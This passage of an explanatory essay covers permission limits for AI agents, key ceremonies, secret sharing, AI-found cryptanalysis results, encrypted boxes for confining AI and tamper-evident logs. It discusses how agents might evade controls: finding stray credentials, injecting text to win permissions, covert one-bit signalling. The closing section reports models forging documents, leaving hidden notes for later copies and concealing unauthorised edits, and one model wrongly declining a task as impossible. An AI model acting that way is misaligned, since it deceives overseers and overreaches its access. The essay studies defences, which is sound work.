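The role ceilings alone reduced this to an average of 22.35 points, a cut of 27.9%. Adding the classifier reduced it to 4.85 points, a total cut of 84.4%. The fixed rules made no further difference because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

These percentages overstate the system's performance in one respect, because they count every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that refused everything would score 100%. The full system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks. In a real company, those tasks would fail or go to a person for approval.

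Before running the tests, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task required, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. The strictest one reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed.

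Noyan thinks more training would probably not fix this, because some of the permissions are too broad. Permission to read a database, for instance, covers both a public price list and confidential customer records. That permission accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Splitting it by sensitivity would let the classifier allow access to the price list and refuse access to the customer records, although somebody would first have to label the data.

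### Whether a more capable agent can misuse a credential it never received

Noyan argues that a credential absent from the agent's environment cannot be misused, however well the agent reasons or evades oversight, so the protection should last as agents improve. The classifier need not improve with them, because it reads the user's task rather than the agent's behaviour. With 355 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards, and it took about 14 minutes to train. It nonetheless performed about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. (Haiku withheld necessary permissions less often but granted more unnecessary ones.)

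An agent without the key to a database cannot get in, however clever it is about the database's contents. The central claim is therefore correct, but it assumes that the agent cannot get the key, or equivalent access, from somewhere else.

Snowden's case shows one way least privilege can fail. The NSA never issued him his colleagues' credentials, but according to the House Intelligence Committee, he used them. An AI agent might likewise find a password in a file it has permission to read, or persuade a person or another agent to run a command for it. A more capable agent would presumably be better at both.

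The task description is another weak point. Noyan calls trust in the classifier the strongest assumption in the design, since an attacker who can insert text into the description can make the classifier grant too many permissions. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results do not show how often such an attack would succeed. The risk is greater when one agent hands work to another, because the first agent writes the text that determines the second one's permissions. The classifier's small size is an advantage when descriptions are honest, but nobody has shown that it can recognise a dishonest one written by a much stronger model.

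An agent may also need more access than it was first granted. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that agents can choose their next steps based on what they encounter. An agent asked to correct a sales report may discover halfway through that the error is in a database it cannot open. It then has to request more access, and someone has to judge the request. The NSA's re-enrolment emails raised the same problem, but an agent can write a persuasive justification for every task.

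So the guarantee holds regardless of the agent's skill only while the credential stays out of reach, and a skilled agent may be much more likely to reach it. Even with these gaps, task-based permissions could improve on giving an agent everything its department might need, because an agent taken over by an attacker during a simple task would usually hold very little worth stealing.

### Harmless permissions that combine

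Permissions that are appropriate individually can be dangerous in combination. It may be useful to let one agent read the customer database and another send requests to outside websites, but a single agent that can do both can copy customer records to an outsider.

Noyan's fixed rules cover three such pairs, but they are awkward to apply in advance. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to whole departments, the rules reduced three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, measured in risk points, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were blocked because the department held both halves of a forbidden pair, even though the task did not need both.

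As a remedy, Noyan proposes monitoring permissions as the agent uses them. An agent could contact outside websites freely until it read the database, after which it would be blocked from doing so for the rest of the task. Noyan has not tested this version, which would also need a way to handle an agent that saves the data during one task and sends it during another, or passes it to a second agent.

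*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) addresses the second agent. Least privilege concerns what each user or program can access. Parisel's "least autonomy", proposed in July 2026, also covers what an agent could bring about through other agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

Parisel measures how widely an agent's powers are spread across an organisation, which he draws as a tree. The whole company is at the top, with divisions, departments and teams below. To compare two resources, one finds the lowest point in the tree that contains both and counts its depth D, starting from zero at the top. The distance between them is

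F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>,

where F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Resources in the same team are therefore close together, and those in different divisions are far apart.

One of Parisel's examples has two agents. The first can write to the finance department's wire transfers and its queue of signing authorisations. The second can read that queue and the engineering department's release manifest, which usually lists what goes into a new version of some software. Under company policy, authority over the queue can open access to the manifest.

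Finance and engineering both belong to the operations division, at depth 1, and the sensitivity factor is 1.75. The greatest distance between any two things that the pair can reach is thus

1.75 × 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.21875.

The example allows each agent a maximum of 0.5, and both are well within that limit, even when the first agent's total includes everything the second can do. An ordinary review of each agent's permissions would also find nothing excessive. But the first agent can grant an approval that opens the manifest, and it can influence the second agent, which reads the manifest. Parisel's method flags the pair because together they can approve and carry out an action that should have required an independent decision, which is the failure separation of duties is meant to prevent.

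A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. Every agent must stay within its limit, even when the agents it can influence are counted. The organisation must have explicitly authorised every significant line of influence. No two agents may form a combination like the one above.

A computer can do this calculation easily. With 100 agents that each have 50 permitted actions, it takes at most 100 × 99 × 50 × 50, or about 25 million, comparisons, far more than a human reviewer could make. Gathering the information is harder, because somebody has to map every resource, label its sensitivity and record what access each approval grants, and a missing entry can hide a dangerous pair. The NSA could not produce a reliable count of its privileged users, so most organisations would probably struggle to produce a complete map of this kind.

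Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company and has not tested it on a real one. The model ignores the order of events and gives reading a file the same weight in the distance as deleting it. It also treats any message channel as allowing influence in both directions. This is cautious, but a company whose agents all talk to each other could receive so many warnings that its staff ignore them. A warning protects the company only if somebody then changes the permissions.

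### Agents as administrators

An international group of more than 100 contributors, convened by Singapore in 2026, recommends that developers tie an agent's permissions to its current task instead of its standing identity, and that those permissions change as the task changes. The group recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any increase in permissions. It also says companies that use agents should prevent those agents from having excessive access to the machines they run on. The group describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement on managing agents.

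None of this resolves the administrator's case. An agent repairing the system that issues credentials needs the permissions that control everyone else's, and even a perfect classifier would grant them. The organisation can limit how long the agent holds these permissions and require a second approval for each change, but the agent is part of the trusted base while it holds them.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents not use administrator privileges at all. An organisation that follows this advice still needs a person to hold those privileges, and an agent has to convince that person to carry out any action that requires them.

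## The internet's root key and boundaries made of mathematics

Some credentials are too powerful to leave with any one administrator, even briefly. An example is the root key of the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, manages the key through its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Using the key requires about a dozen people, two safes and a room that nobody may enter alone.

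### What the root key does

The domain name system originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which the data's owner makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the root key signs a second set of keys, and those sign the contents of the root zone, the top level of the system. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, keep a copy of the public root key and start their checks from it. Anyone who could sign with the private root key could therefore make these resolvers accept false entries.

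IANA keeps the private key in hardware security modules, which store the key and do the signing themselves, so the key never has to leave the device in readable form. The modules are designed to erase their keys if they detect tampering. They are also disconnected from every network. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* points out that people therefore have to gather around the device whenever they need new signatures.

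### Who has to be in the room

According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, this usually happens four times a year, and each ceremony signs the keys for a three-month period. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists the people who must attend. A typical ceremony works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator leads the ceremony from a script, and an internal witness records any departure from it. A second pair stays in the ceremony room while the first pair is in the safe room, so that nobody is alone in either.
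2. Two safe controllers open the safes. One safe holds the security modules, and the other holds smartcards in deposit boxes.
3. Three cryptographic officers take out their cards. Each deposit box needs two physical keys, one of which IANA keeps and the other the officer.
4. The officers use their cards to activate a module. Each module has seven cards, and any three are enough.
5. A representative of Verisign, the company that holds the keys awaiting signature, confirms a digital fingerprint of the request. The module then signs.

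The officers are volunteers with no affiliation to IANA, ICANN or Verisign, as APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) notes. Their cards only prove that they are entitled to activate the module. The cards do not contain the root key and do not leave the building, according to a post on a network operators' mailing list, NANOG (2010). An officer who stole one could not use it without access to the module and two more cards.

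An outside auditor has to attend the ceremonies, members of the public and the press can apply to watch in person, and IANA streams them online. This observation is a detection control that backs up the structural rule that the module does nothing without three cards. The audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions, according to IANA (2026).

The designers set a numerical target for collusion. The Internet Society quotes it as a chance of less than one in a million that conspirators could compromise the key, if 5% of the participants are dishonest. The cards alone would not achieve this. If each of the seven officers has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of them are is about 0.00376, or 1 in 266. Suppose the conspirators also need both safe controllers and the administrator. The chance then falls to

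0.00376 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.00000047,

or about 1 in 2 million. This simplified calculation assumes, like the p² estimate for two approvers, that one person's dishonesty tells you nothing about another's. A government that could threaten one participant could probably threaten several.

Requiring so many people and locks also makes the ceremony more likely to fail. In February 2020 a faulty lock on one of the safes delayed a ceremony by several days, until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Three officers are enough for a ceremony, but IANA tries to have at least four in case one cannot take part.

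### Replacing the key

IANA changed the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. The change has to happen slowly because resolvers all over the world must add the new key to their own lists before it starts signing. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before the change. IANA is due to revoke the old key in January 2027 and remove it that March.

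Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, reported no major disruption in the first days of the root key change. One administrator reported that servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key. The root key's trusted base thus includes many machines that ICANN does not control. IANA now intends to keep each new key on standby for about two years, which would let it switch sooner in an emergency.

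### Splitting a secret

IANA keeps an encrypted backup of the root key in case the modules fail. Seven other people, the recovery key share holders, each have a piece of what is needed to decrypt it, and decryption requires five of them. A lock or a processor can enforce such a rule, but in 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to enforce one with arithmetic alone.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 7, in which the only numbers are 0 to 6 and counting past 6 returns to 0. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

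f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 7).

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each person receives one other point on the line:

- f(1) = 8, which is 1 modulo 7, so the first share is (1, 1).
- f(2) = 11, which is 4 modulo 7, so the second share is (2, 4).
- f(3) = 14, which is 0 modulo 7, so the third share is (3, 0).

Two points determine a line, so any two people can calculate its value at x = 0. For the first and second, the value rises from 1 to 4 in one step, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 1 gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. For the second and third, the value changes by 0 − 4 = −4 in one step, which is again 3 modulo 7, and going back two steps from 4 gives 4 − 6 = −2, or 5. For the first and third, the value changes by −1, or 6 modulo 7, over two steps, so the slope is 3 and going back one step from 1 again gives 5.

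The first person alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 1), so the secret and the slope must add up to 1 modulo 7. Every possible secret has a slope that fits:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Since the slope was equally likely to be any of the seven numbers, all seven secrets remain equally likely. The first person's chance of guessing the secret is still 1 in 7, the same as before receiving the share. A faster computer does not help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret. The same reasoning applies to the other two shares. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess. A system can require three people instead of two by replacing the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

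The scheme's security also depends on how the shares are created and used. Whoever divides the secret knows it and has to erase it. If the slope is predictable, one share is enough to recover the secret. When two people combine their shares, the computer they use holds the secret. One of them can also lie. If the second person submits (2, 5) instead of (2, 4), the calculation gives 4, and the basic scheme can't detect the error. As with the two-signature cheque, the holder of one share may be able to talk a colleague into providing the other.

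### Absent information and hard problems

Shamir's scheme has information-theoretic security, which means that the attacker does not have the information needed to find the secret. Most cryptography has only computational security, which means that the attacker has that information, but people believe the calculation would take too long.

The root key itself is an example. It uses RSA, a method in which the public key includes the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Finding them is easy for 15 (3 × 5), but the root key's number has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to factor a number that long in any realistic time on existing computers. Every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the number, so anyone who could factor it would not need access to the safes, the smartcards or the officers.

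Information-theoretic security would be preferable, but it is often impractical or impossible. Perfect encryption needs a secret key at least as long as all the messages it protects combined. If anyone can check a signature with a public key, an attacker with unlimited computing power could forge one by trying every possible signature until one passed.

For computational security, the work factor is the effort required by the best attack anyone has found so far. A large work factor may mean the problem is hard, or that not enough clever people have tried to solve it.

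### What AI models had found by late 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found them.

The first was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for new standards and had survived two rounds of expert review. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they didn't know whether anyone could. The model found such a symmetry, and the work, including checking the attack, took about 60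 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The Hacker News (2026) reported the estimated effort needed to recover a key before and after. The figures for the two larger versions are in basic logic operations, so they are not directly comparable with the figure for the smallest version.

| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
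|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

Breaking HAWK-256 now takes 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, times less computation. HAWK-256 was the smallest version, which the designers had deliberately weakened as a target for attackers, and the larger versions are still impractical to break. But restoring their intended strength would double the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, although Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

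The second target was AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The model sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody could carry it out. At first the model declined to look for an attack, claiming that improving on existing work was impossible. It succeeded after a researcher sent a few messages telling it to aim higher. Finding the attack took about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

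Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results in Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). He considered the AES result a small increment, but the HAWK attack worried him more because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it.

Green expects ciphers such as AES to hold up fairly well because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods are more exposed because they need a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a shortcut held by the key's owner, and only a handful of known mathematical problems provide this. Green thinks too few people have studied those problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. He also thinks checking is now the bottleneck,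 since models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. A HAWK attack is easy to check by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key.

That summer, models tested on a new benchmark of cryptographic methods also found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI. The researchers believe nobody had noticed it before. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the findings "still early results" but worth watching.

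Anthropic said in July that the HAWK attack did not affect lattice cryptography in general, but on 30 November it published a different result with wider implications for the field. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced a quantum algorithm that weakens, in theory, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to protect data from quantum computers. The algorithm outperforms older attacks only when the keys are far larger than any in use.

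The attack is impractical at the sizes in use. A review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking even the smallest versions would take more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, a Slovak report. But the attack has affected confidence in the "structured" lattices that both standards use, whose regular patterns make the schemes more efficient. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks made no use of this structure. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The review group expects improvements to the attack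 but does not know whether they will ever threaten real keys. It recommends hybrid systems that combine schemes based on different mathematics.

None of these results broke anything in everyday use. They suggest that a work factor estimate can become outdated within days, and that the discovery may come from a system that someone hoped to confine with the same mathematics. Shamir's scheme avoids this risk because a set of shares below the threshold contains no information about the secret, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

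### Running an AI system under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, published "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI" on the forum LessWrong. He proposed confining an AI system with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version hides each number by adding a secret key, again modulo 7. If the key is 4, then 2 becomes 6 and 3 becomes 0. A computer without the key can add these hidden numbers to get 6. The owner, who knows that two numbers were added, subtracts the key twice and gets 6 − 8 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7, the correct sum of 2 and 3. This version handles only addition. A fully homomorphic scheme also handles multiplication, and the two operations together are enough for any computation. Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published the first such scheme in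 2009.

Christiano's box would work in three steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI program and its data, and keep the key on a separate machine.
2. The main computer runs the encrypted program. It performs the same sequence of operations whatever the AI is calculating, so the AI cannot signal to the outside through the timing of its activity.
3. The separate machine decrypts one agreed output and nothing else.

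An ordinary sandbox has to refuse every improper request, and a clever program can look for one the designers forgot to block. An AI inside the encrypted box makes no requests. If it wrote a plan to take over the computer, the computer would process the plan as encrypted numbers, like any other data.

However, this protection depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. Most practical schemes of this kind rely on structured lattices, in which Anthropic has lost some confidence. The November algorithm poses no practical threat to these schemes, but an AI system worth confining this way might be much better at cryptanalysis than the people who chose the scheme. The protection also requires trusting the machine that holds the key and the people who can use it.

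Speed is the more immediate obstacle. Homomorphic encryption typically makes a computation thousands to millions of times slower. If a model normally takes one second to answer a question, it would take nearly three hours with a slowdown of 10,000, and more than 11 days with a slowdown of a million. Large models already need warehouses of expensive processors, so nobody is likely to run one this way soon, and a company that did would be far behind its competitors.

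Even if the encryption took no extra computation, someone would still have to read the output, or the box would be pointless. The output must be decrypted to be read, and it could contain a persuasive lie or a program with a hidden flaw. Limiting its length helps because it leaves the AI fewer messages to choose from. A yes-or-no answer allows two, while 20 bits allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Christiano wanted a program instead of a person to examine the output. He imagined asking the AI to design a safe successor and releasing the design only if it passed an automatic check. This requires a definition of "safe" precise enough for a program to verify, which nobody yet knows how to write.

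Some answers are much easier to check. If the operators ask for the prime factors of a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, however clever or dishonest the AI is. They should still specify the order of the factors, because an AI that may answer either "3 and 5" or "5 and 3" can use the choice to send a one-bit message of its own.

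## Certificate Transparency and append-only logs

IANA uses the root key only four times a year, so it can gather a dozen people for each use. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, sign tens of millions of certificates a day and can't work that way. Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs for monitoring them. An authority can still vouch for an impostor, but doing so in secret is much harder.

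A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. A browser checks the certificate before it trusts the site, and it accepts certificates from hundreds of authorities. As Kong, James and colleagues explain in *CTng* (2026), each of these authorities can issue a certificate for any site. Even an authority that has never dealt with a bank can issue a valid certificate in the bank's name. Anyone who holds the matching private key and can divert the bank's traffic can then impersonate the bank. This makes every authority an insider in the web's trust system, with far more access than it needs to serve its own customers.

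### The DigiNotar breach

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to Fox-IT's final report on the investigation, *Black Tulip* (2012), the intruder reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

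It had missed at least one, which covered Google's subdomains. Somebody posted that certificate publicly on 28 August. By then an attacker had spent weeks using it to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

Like IANA, DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module that staff activated with smartcards. While a key was active, anyone who controlled the servers could use the module to sign, so the intruder did not need to steal a key. Some servers automatically signed routine lists of revoked certificates, which suggests that their keys were active during the breach. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had used the cards.

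The issuing servers also kept their own logs. The intruder had full administrative rights on those servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering with the logs. Saltzer and Schroeder had foreseen this problem with compromise recording on computers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. The trust system's rules therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate from the affected authorities, including the genuine ones.

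### How a certificate gets into a public log

The DigiNotar breach helped to motivate Certificate Transparency. Laurie (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original specification, RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, revised it in 2021 as RFC 9162. The web still runs on the first version, and Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, knows of no implementation of the second. Both use the same kind of log, and a certificate usually enters it as follows:

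1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several log operators.
2. Each operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its log within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
4. The browser refuses the certificate unless it carries enough timestamps, usually two, from logs that the browser trusts.
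5. Monitors download the new entries and look for names that concern them. Anyone can run a monitor.

Major browsers reject certificates that haven't been logged, which gives authorities a reason to log everything. A dishonest authority can still sign a false certificate and keep it out of the logs, but those browsers won't accept it. If the authority does log the certificate, the site's owner has a chance to see it. With a 24-hour limit, the entry can take up to two days to appear, because the operator can take a day to add it and then show readers a summary of the log that is a day old.

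### A tree with eight entries

The log's operator is also an insider and might want to remove an embarrassing entry. The defence uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

The operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. For a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The operator repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains.

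| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h1–8 |
| Halves | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Leaves | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

For example, h3–4 is the hash of h3 joined with h4, and h1–4 is the hash of h1–2 joined with h3–4. A change to any entry changes its leaf and every hash above it, up to the root. The operator regularly signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. The result, called the signed tree head, commits the operator to the entire contents of the log.

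An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator supplies h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The reader, who already has the certificate, does the rest:

1. Hash the certificate's log entry to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
3. Combine h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
4. Combine h1–4 with h5–8 to get the root, and compare it with the signed one.

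To fake a proof for a certificate that is not in the log, the operator would have to invent three hashes that lead to the signed root, which would mean breaking the hash function. The security is therefore computational, like that of the root key. The log hashes leaves and higher nodes slightly differently, so the operator cannot pass off a higher node as an entry.

The proof for eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2<sup>3</sup>. Each doubling of the log adds only one more. A log with 2<sup>30</sup> entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes, which come to

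30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose a reader kept the signed root from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8. The reader hashes h1–4 with h5–6 and checks the result against the old root. The reader then hashes h5–6 with h7–8 to get h5–8, hashes h1–4 with h5–8, and checks the result against the new root.

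The same h1–4 and h5–6 have to work in both calculations. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the new tree would need a different h1–4, and that value would no longer give the old root. For a log of 2<sup>30</sup> entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

The operator can still alter or delete anything on its own computers, but it cannot then prove to someone who kept an earlier tree head that the log has only been added to. A tree head is small enough for anyone to keep. Nobody outside DigiNotar held a comparable record of its logs.

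### The Symantec certificates

The logs got an early test in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. An authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it on 14 September. According to Somogyi and Eijdenberg's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015), it was a draft certificate from an internal test, valid for one day, and Google had no reason to believe that users were at risk. It appeared in public logs because Chrome had started that year to require logging for "extended validation" certificates, which are supposed to involve stricter identity checks.

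Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the public logs. Symantec audited again and found 164 more certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, dates the practice to 2009.

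Outsiders using the logs noticed in minutes what Symantec's first investigation had missed. But the logs held only part of the evidence, because most kinds of certificate did not yet have to be logged. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016 and to undergo an outside audit of whether its internal logs were protected against tampering.

### Different histories for different readers

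A consistency proof compares the log with what the operator showed the same reader earlier, so it does not establish that the operator shows everyone the same log. Suppose entry 3 is a false certificate for a bank. The operator could build a second tree with a harmless certificate in that position, sign both roots, and show the first tree to the victims and the second to the bank. Every proof would verify in both trees. The operator has to keep up this split-view attack indefinitely, because two signed tree heads with the same number of entries and different roots prove misconduct. Laurie and colleagues leave defence against this attack out of their specification and accept that readers must meanwhile treat each log as a trusted third party.

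A dishonest operator may not need a second tree, because it can sign a timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log. Treitz found that no browser in the study checks for an inclusion proof, partly because asking the operator about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting.

The main defence at present is to require timestamps from two logs. A false certificate then stays hidden only if both operators cooperate with the authority. But the authority chooses the logs, as Kong and colleagues point out, so a dishonest authority can choose dishonest operators. According to Treitz, Chrome and Firefox each trust seven operators. If each of the seven has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that two particular operators are both corrupt is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least two of the seven are corrupt is about 1 in 500.

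Google also audits timestamps by collecting a sample from Chrome users who agree to share those they receive, then checking that the certificates are in the logs. Treitz found in a formal analysis that such auditing can remove the need to trust a log operator. In practice, whether auditing detects an attack depends on the sample. If browsers reported one in every 10,000 false certificates they received, an attack on 300,000 people would produce about 30 reports, but an attack on one person would almost always go undetected.

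In another proposal, known as gossip, readers compare tree heads with each other. Treitz finds that gossip does not remove the need for an honest log. One difficulty is that readers will find no discrepancy if the operator leaves a certificate out of everyone's tree. Kong and colleagues report that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for Certificate Transparency. *Fortress* (2026) explores using users' existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app, instead of a separate gossip system.

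transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a more organised version. A witness is an independent party that adds its signature to a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. Readers then require signatures from at least N of M witnesses. Two conflicting trees would need 2N signatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to sign both. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of ten signatures, that means

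2 × 10 − 15 = 5 dishonest witnesses.

With a requirement of eight, one would be enough. A higher requirement is safer, but fewer witnesses can be offline before the log stops working. The network had 15 devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team was responsible for all of them, and transparency.dev wants more independent operators. Fifteen witnesses running the same software could also share a flaw, as two copies of an AI model would.

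Kong and colleagues have built a prototype in which 32 monitors jointly approve what browsers receive, and it tolerates up to eight corrupt monitors. Google plans a larger change, which should start in 2027 according to Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is drafting the format. Each certificate authority would keep its own log, and each certificate would contain an inclusion proof and signatures from outside parties. A browser could then check that a certificate had been logged without telling anyone which site the user was visiting.

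All these defences rely on software that counts the signatures correctly. OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (July 2026) recorded a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying signatures on software. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but one compromised log was enough to meet that requirement.

### A public record that its owner missed

An intact log can still go unread. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a resolver that millions of devices use. Cloudflare, which runs the resolver, had not authorised any of them, and all 12 were in the public logs.

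Cloudflare was better placed than most organisations to notice the unauthorised certificates, because it runs logs and a monitor that warns its customers about such certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why it missed them. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare had so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not keep up with reviewing alerts by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

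Outsiders noticed the certificates instead, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before a public one prompted an investigation on 3 September 2025. That day, Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina said that it had issued them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The discovery was partly luck, because most software that connects to resolvers does not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left these out of the logs and they would have worked just as well with that software.

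The structural part of Certificate Transparency is the tree and its proofs, which stop the operator from quietly changing the record even if nobody understands the entries. The detection part depends on someone reading the log and recognising a false certificate. Witnesses don't help with detection, because they check only that the log has grown consistently.

False certificates are unusually easy for a domain's owner to recognize. Even if a false certificate for google.com is technically perfect, Google knows that it didn't request it. Making the certificate look more normal therefore doesn't help a forger. But this works only if the domain has an owner who checks the logs. Symantec issued 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains, which had no owners who could have objected.

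### Logging what an AI agent does

Companies can log AI agents similarly. A typical design places a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each request, the gateway records the time, the agent's identity, the tool, the request's details and the result. It may also store the user's instructions and any reasoning the model wrote down. The agent should have no write access to the log, as in Jing's four-role system. If the gateway also arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and sends each tree head to an outside party, an agent that later takes over the gateway cannot rewrite earlier entries without detection.

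Models have already interfered with records in other ways. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the kind of report developers publish about new models, describes outside tests in which an early version forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. Anthropic described such concealment as rare.

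An append-only log alone would not have solved either problem, because it preserves forged documents just as it does genuine ones and cannot record an edit that is never submitted to it. Software change histories are usually kept in Git, which already links entries by hashes, so the existing entries could have been intact even though the record as a whole was misleading.

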